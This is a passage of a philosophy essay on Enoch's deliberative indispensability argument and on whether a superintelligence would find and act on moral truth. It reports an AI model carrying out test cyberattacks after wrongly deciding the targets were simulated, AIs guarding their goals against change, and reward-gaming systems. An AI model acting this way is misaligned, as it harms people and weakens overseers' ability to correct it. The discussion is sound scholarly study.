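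In his reply to Baker and Mary Leng, *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, Enoch defends the comparison with mathematics and says that his indispensability argument is in some respects more secure than the usual mathematical ones. He also considers possible counterparts of "easy-road" nominalism. Nominalists deny that numbers exist, and easy-road nominalists say that scientists may go on using mathematics without believing in numbers or rewriting their theories to leave them out.

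One could take a similar view of deliberation. Perhaps a deliberator can assume that there are reasons to be found without believing it, as a barrister may assume that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence. But a barrister can do her job well even if she knows that her client is guilty, whereas Enoch would say that someone who was sure there were no reasons would no longer have any point in deliberating.

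### Deliberating in order to find things out

Several philosophers think the argument can survive these objections. Lutz (2021), in *In Defense of Deliberative Indispensability*, maintains that the objections do not undermine its core and that the argument is much stronger than its critics claim. Vesper (2025), in *No Normative Output Without Normative Input*, argues that it is defensible with some refinements. He also thinks it succeeds against quasi-realism, which he describes as the view that we are internally but not externally justified in believing in mind-independent normative facts.

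One of Lutz's arguments targets Truth-Directedness itself. It concerns a person who has exactly your experiences, all of them produced by a deceiving demon. Many philosophers think that this person's beliefs, though nearly all false, are as justified as yours. According to Kelley's *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Lutz concludes that any account that satisfies Truth-Directedness will get this case wrong. Kelley disagrees, and she seems to be right. McPherson and Plunkett's requirement leaves room for accounts on which responsible pursuit of the truth is enough for justification, and the demon's victim may pursue it as responsibly as anyone.

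Kelley accepts the requirement and tries to rebuild Enoch's argument to meet it. Suppose you want to find out where to buy lion's mane mushrooms. You decide to try the farmers' market, then whether to drive or walk, then how to get around an accident blocking the road. These practical decisions are part of finding out. Even inquiry done entirely in the head can require such decisions, since a chess player may have to decide which moves to think about.

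So instead of Enoch's projects that we may not give up, Kelley appeals to projects that are part of being a successful inquirer, for creatures like us. (Her word "zetetic" means having to do with inquiry.) A successful inquirer is someone whose inquiries reach the truth often enough. Deliberation qualifies because it is part of inquiry, whereas eating and sleeping only make inquiry possible. Kelley claims only that a common and important kind of inquiry involves deliberation and would probably fail without it. If deliberation requires a belief in irreducibly normative truths, then on her account that belief is justified by its place in the search for truth.

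A critic might say that planning a trip to the market requires only facts about which route is quickest. Kelley answers that you still have to settle whether taking the quickest route makes the most sense. Anyone who rejected Enoch's third premise will reject her answer too, and she doesn't claim to make that premise more plausible.

Her account mentions truth, but she sees that this isn't enough. An account that called a method acceptable if inquiry needs it and it is unreliable would also mention truth. She therefore adds that the connection with truth must itself give us some reason to think the method reliable. To show that her account meets this requirement, she argues that if a method that successful inquiry depends on were unreliable, we would usually notice eventually and stop trusting it. We would then lose our reason to engage in the projects it supports, and there would be few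 successful inquirers. Since there are many, she concludes that, special circumstances aside, the methods that inquiry depends on are reliable.

This is persuasive about eyesight, because people whose eyes mislead them bump into things and learn to be careful. But it is hard to see how anyone would notice that a belief in irreducibly normative truths was false. Enoch thinks that such truths cause nothing, so their existence makes no difference to whether you find the mushrooms. Kelley says that special circumstances may defeat her argument, including cases in which we could not discover that a method was unreliable. The belief she wants to defend looks like such a case.

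Her answer to Worsnip adds to the difficulty. In a note she says that he understands indispensability too strictly. On her view, a method can be indispensable to deliberation even if we could succeed without it, provided that giving up the beliefs it yields would badly undermine our reasons to deliberate. This makes Worsnip's objection less pressing, although Enoch himself wrote of having "any chance" of success. But people can do what they have little reason to do, so someone who gave up the belief in normative truths might still deliberate and find the mushrooms. If inquiry needs the belief only in this weaker sense, the success of inquiry is weaker evidence that the belief is true.

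Kelley also says, in another note, that McPherson and Plunkett's three cases should stop looking like counterexamples once we appreciate how central deliberation is to inquiry. Yet Sparky receives all of Sally's evidence without having to decide where to look for it. By Kelley's standard, Sally still has a justification that Sparky lacks, and this is as odd as before. Marjorie, too, needs to believe that her decisions have effects in order to plan an inquiry.

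So Kelley mostly leaves Enoch's problem in place. She explains well how deliberation helps us find out about mushrooms, but Enoch needs a connection between deliberation and the truth of what it presupposes. She concedes that her account may permit an unreliable method if our inquiries as a whole would suffer badly without it, and replies that most current theories of knowledge and justification allow such trade-offs. Even if they do, a critic of Enoch can say that the belief in irreducibly normative truths is just such a case, a false belief on which much successful inquiry depends.

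McPherson and Plunkett consider three other ways to rescue the idea. First, a realist could argue that inquiry needs truths about what we ought to believe, and that a few moral truths are a small addition to those. McPherson and Plunkett doubt that inquiry needs them. When we wonder whether it is raining, we think about the rain, not about what we ought to believe. Even if an oracle told us that there were no truths about what we ought to believe, we would still have good reason to find out whether it was raining. Second, a constructivist could connect deliberation directly to the normative facts by saying that deliberation creates them, but Enoch insists that we discover them. Third, Enoch could give up on epistemic justification and say only that we have practical reasons to believe in normative truths. Every deliberator would then be in something like Hallie's position, with good reason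 to hold a belief for which she has no evidence.

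## If robust realism were true, would a superintelligence converge on moral truth?

Some people argue that if there are moral truths, an AI far more intelligent than any human, a superintelligence, would discover them just as it would discover truths of physics, and would then behave well. Those who fear AI often imagine a machine that pursues a worthless goal with enormous skill. In Nick Bostrom's standard example, it turns all matter, including us, into paperclips. Optimists reply that a machine clever enough to do this would notice that paperclips aren't worth it.

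Defenders of this reply often cite a case of Derek Parfit's. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. This preference seems plainly irrational, and a fully rational man would presumably give it up, as a fully rational machine would give up paperclips. But Parfit's man makes no factual mistake. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. If his preference is irrational, it isn't because he lacks information or plans badly, and it is unclear why more information or better planning would lead him to give it up.

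Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more careful argument. They argue that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who say that a superintelligence would escape our control imagine a mind like ours but more capable, but when they say it could have any goal, they mean only skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine would have to reason like the general to threaten humanity. If a Go program can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, they ask, why couldn't it also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go? Humans can reconsider their goals, and Müller and Cannon see no reason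 why a more intelligent agent couldn't, though they don't predict that a superintelligence would be good.

The argument from realism to a well-behaved superintelligence requires that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would come to know them, and that it would then act on them. Enoch's indispensability argument, if sound, supports at most the first of these, and only with help from his argument about conflicts. A superintelligence that found Enoch convincing would still not know whether its reasons favoured making paperclips. If it couldn't deliberate, like McPherson and Plunkett's Sparky, it might lack even Enoch's grounds for thinking that there are any reasons.

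### Would it know the moral truths?

Robust realism makes moral knowledge harder to explain. If normative truths cause nothing, as Enoch thinks, they can't cause anyone to believe them. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), Enoch agrees that realists must explain how we have access to these truths.

Evolutionary debunking arguments make the problem more pressing. They hold that evolution shaped our moral beliefs for reasons unconnected with their truth, so we should not trust those beliefs. For example, ancestors who looked after their children left more descendants, which is probably why we think we should look after ours. Sharon Street gave the best-known version in 2006. She argues that if natural selection had no connection with the moral truths, our beliefs would match them only by luck. If there was a connection, realists must say that selection favoured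 ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street argues that this is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one that parents who look after their children have more surviving children.

Gloor uses the debunking argument against irreducible normativity. He compares our moral intuitions with our sense that babies are cute and honey is sweet. He applies the argument both to particular moral beliefs and to the feeling that morality is objective, which may also have evolved because it made people cooperate better. If a realist says that grasping normative truths helped our ancestors survive, Gloor replies that the truths would then have to affect our brains in ways we could presumably describe physically, which would make them natural facts. He doesn't think debunking arguments are decisive. He also thinks naturalist realists escape them, because it is easy to explain why creatures would evolve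 to value pleasure or getting what they want.

Enoch thinks our normative beliefs often match the normative truths although neither causes the other, and he takes the challenge to be explaining this correlation. His explanation is that evolution "aims", metaphorically, at survival or something like it, and that survival is by and large good. Creatures who believe that survival and what promotes it are good are more likely to survive. So selection favours these beliefs, which happen to be true, and reflection then makes them more consistent. Enoch calls this agreement between beliefs and truths a pre-established harmony without God.

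Lenman finds this incredible. Since the goodness of survival can't have influenced evolution, it is luck that evolution selects for something good, and Lenman notes that Enoch concedes as much. Lenman also thinks the explanation is circular. Enoch supports the claim that survival is good by saying it is hard to deny. But creatures who evolved to survive would find it hard to deny even if it were false, and the reliability of such intuitions is what is in question.

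Enoch could fairly answer that every defence of a basic method, even perception, is circular in this way. But the senses can correct one another, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. It is harder to see what could correct the belief that survival is good, except other normative intuitions with the same history.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder have no major objection to Enoch's explanation but think he has answered too easy a question. Suppose that people in some country believe purple hats are sacred because an ancient king liked them. If we may assume that purple hats really are sacred, we can explain why the belief is true by citing the king's taste. But nobody would think the belief well founded. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the real problem is that, on Enoch's view, we would find a moral judgement plausible for exactly the same reasons whether it was true or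 false, so the fact that it seems plausible can't indicate that it is true.

Enoch replies that we should give up any theory of knowledge on which nobody can know that racist discrimination is unjust. Björnsson and Francén Olinder point out that we could instead give up the claim that moral facts cause nothing. They add that some premises of Enoch's arguments for robust realism are normative. One must be the premise that giving up deliberation is not rationally acceptable. If robust realism implied that we can't know any normative truths, we couldn't know that premise.

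### From evolution to training

Enoch's explanation concerns evolved creatures, and he does not claim that it extends to machines. If we extended it, training would replace natural selection, and whatever the training rewards would replace survival. A system rewarded for high scores in a video game might come to believe that high scores are good, if it formed normative beliefs at all. By Enoch's reasoning, its beliefs would tend to be true only if high scores happened to be good. So his explanation gives no general reason to expect a superintelligence to find the moral truth. At best, it suggests that a system will tend to have true normative beliefs if its developers reward the right things, and they would have to know what those things were.

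Language models are a more favourable case, because they learn from human writing. If evolution gave us roughly true moral beliefs, a system that took on our beliefs would have roughly true ones too. But it would take on our mistakes as well, and it could learn to predict what people say about cruelty without believing that cruelty is wrong.

Defenders of convergence answer that a good enough reasoner can get beyond its starting point. Humans learned calculus even though evolution didn't prepare our ancestors for it. A superintelligence would surely know a lot of mathematics, and on many views mathematical facts cause nothing either. If it could know those facts, defenders see no reason why it couldn't know moral ones.

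This is probably the best argument that a superintelligence would have moral knowledge, but mathematicians can often expose a mistake by deriving a contradiction from it, whereas a false moral view may be consistent. A machine that began with a deep conviction that paperclips are good might reflect for a very long time and only make its views about paperclips more coherent. A realist can therefore think that humans are approaching the moral truth because we began with some true moral beliefs, and that a mind that began with different beliefs would never find it.

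### Would it act on what it knew?

Even a superintelligence that knew every moral truth might not care about them. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Dung defends the thesis against two arguments in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024).

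One argument for convergence is that moral insight is part of intelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, cites evidence about psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely linked to learning to respond to evidence in general. If so, we couldn't easily build a very intelligent system that lacked moral sensitivity. In a short summary of the paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis.

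Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals. The thesis allows that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever written, but if all it wants is paperclips, it has no motive to do what the papers recommend. It also usually has a motive to keep its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has reason to keep that desire, because without it he might join the other side. Dung agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, but thinks it might never want to.

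This reply assumes that nothing can motivate a superintelligence unless it serves a goal the system already has. That is close to David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move us to act, and many who expect convergence reject it. Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh them.

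Humans seem to revise their final goals, which is awkward for Dung. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since people who lose their faith or give up a political cause seem to change what they want for its own sake. His better suggestion is that humans and AI systems are very different, so reasoning may influence our final goals without influencing theirs.

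The other argument Dung answers is Olle Häggström's, which relies on motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated, at least to some degree, to do it. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if internalism is true, this knowledge would motivate it to act on them. In a 2020 survey Dung cites, many metaethicists accepted or leaned toward these premises, about 65% for moral realism and about 41% for internalism. But he also notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

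Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung grants the strongest version of internalism but argues that even this wouldn't ensure that a superintelligence acts morally. Strong internalists accept that there could be amoralists, people who understand moral debates very well but are unmoved by them. They say that when an amoralist calls killing wrong, he isn't making a genuine moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement either.

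A defender of convergence might reply that this machine isn't really superintelligent, because it doesn't know that killing is wrong. But it could still predict, plan and invent better than anyone, which is enough to make it dangerous. If internalism is true, such a machine lacks moral knowledge. Otherwise, it may have that knowledge and ignore it.

Enoch's realism doesn't change this. Björnsson and Francén Olinder report that in his book he answers the objection that realists can't explain how moral judgements motivate us. To meet that objection, he needs to show that realism is compatible with how moral judgements motivate people. The convergence argument requires the much stronger claim that they would decisively motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent. Clarke-Doane's doubt whether any fact could settle what to do is another reason to question that claim.

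Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give a small present-day example in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that an Anthropic model often carried out cyberattacks in tests even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, though it also often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated.

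Dung's positive evidence for the orthogonality thesis comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximize a reward they specify. They can train a system to be excellent at maximizing almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung infers that a system's goals are independent of its ability, provided we can treat the reward as its goal. He leaves open whether developers could produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward. If only some rewards would work, intelligence would constrain goals, though not necessarily toward moral ones.

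Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is similarly cautious about whether most people with power, given superintelligent advisers, would come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. Realism makes moral agreement more likely, but Forethought thinks the true view would probably strike most of us as very strange, even alien. If moral beliefs needn't motivate action, people might accept this view and ignore it. If moral beliefs do motivate action, people might avoid learning the truth, as some of us avoid conversations about how much we should give to charity. An AI that protected its present goals would have a similar reason to avoid moral inquiry that might change them.

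### Convergence without realism

Different minds might also come to agree about morality even if there were no independent moral truths. According to the "convergent morality thesis", more than a tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would end up wanting roughly the same things after extended reflection. Its author puts the probability at about 75%, but warns that this number isn't robust.

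The main evidence for convergence comes from humans. When we reflect, we often reach conclusions that we could have persuaded our earlier selves to accept. Many of us also take thoughtful people's moral opinions more seriously the longer they have considered a question. Perhaps this would extend to other minds that evolved in societies. In the thesis's example, one society values only paperclips and another values only staples. Both would probably prohibit stealing, because a society without theft makes more of whatever it wants.

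This example shows how agreement could arise without moral truths, but also how limited it might be. The two societies would agree about theft and still disagree about what to do with the galaxy. The author recognizes the problem and gives a 45% probability that human morality will converge on something that some alien minds would reach too, and another 40% that even humans will end up wanting significantly different things. The higher overall figure presumably also reflects the more speculative idea that many minds might come to share an aim by bargaining.

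Forethought is more doubtful. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose, and this agreement could break down once technology lets everyone pursue exactly what they want. Forethought adds that we have done very little moral reflection so far, so our views may still diverge, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same place are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two anti-realists who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise happiness, could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain to build to produce them. Without moral facts to settle such questions, it is hard to see why different starting points would lead to the same answers.

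In a reply to the convergent morality thesis, Gloor distinguishes two kinds of moral realism that would have clear implications for what altruists should do. The first is irreducible realism, which Enoch defends and Gloor rejects. The second is a naturalist view on which the true morality is whatever people who want to do the most moral or altruistic thing would agree on after ideal reflection. Gloor thinks the strongest form of this view is almost certainly false, though he expects some convergence.

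On this naturalist view, convergence is part of what it means for there to be a true morality, so this kind of realism guarantees some agreement. But it guarantees agreement only among people who already want to do what is moral, which would exclude a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips.
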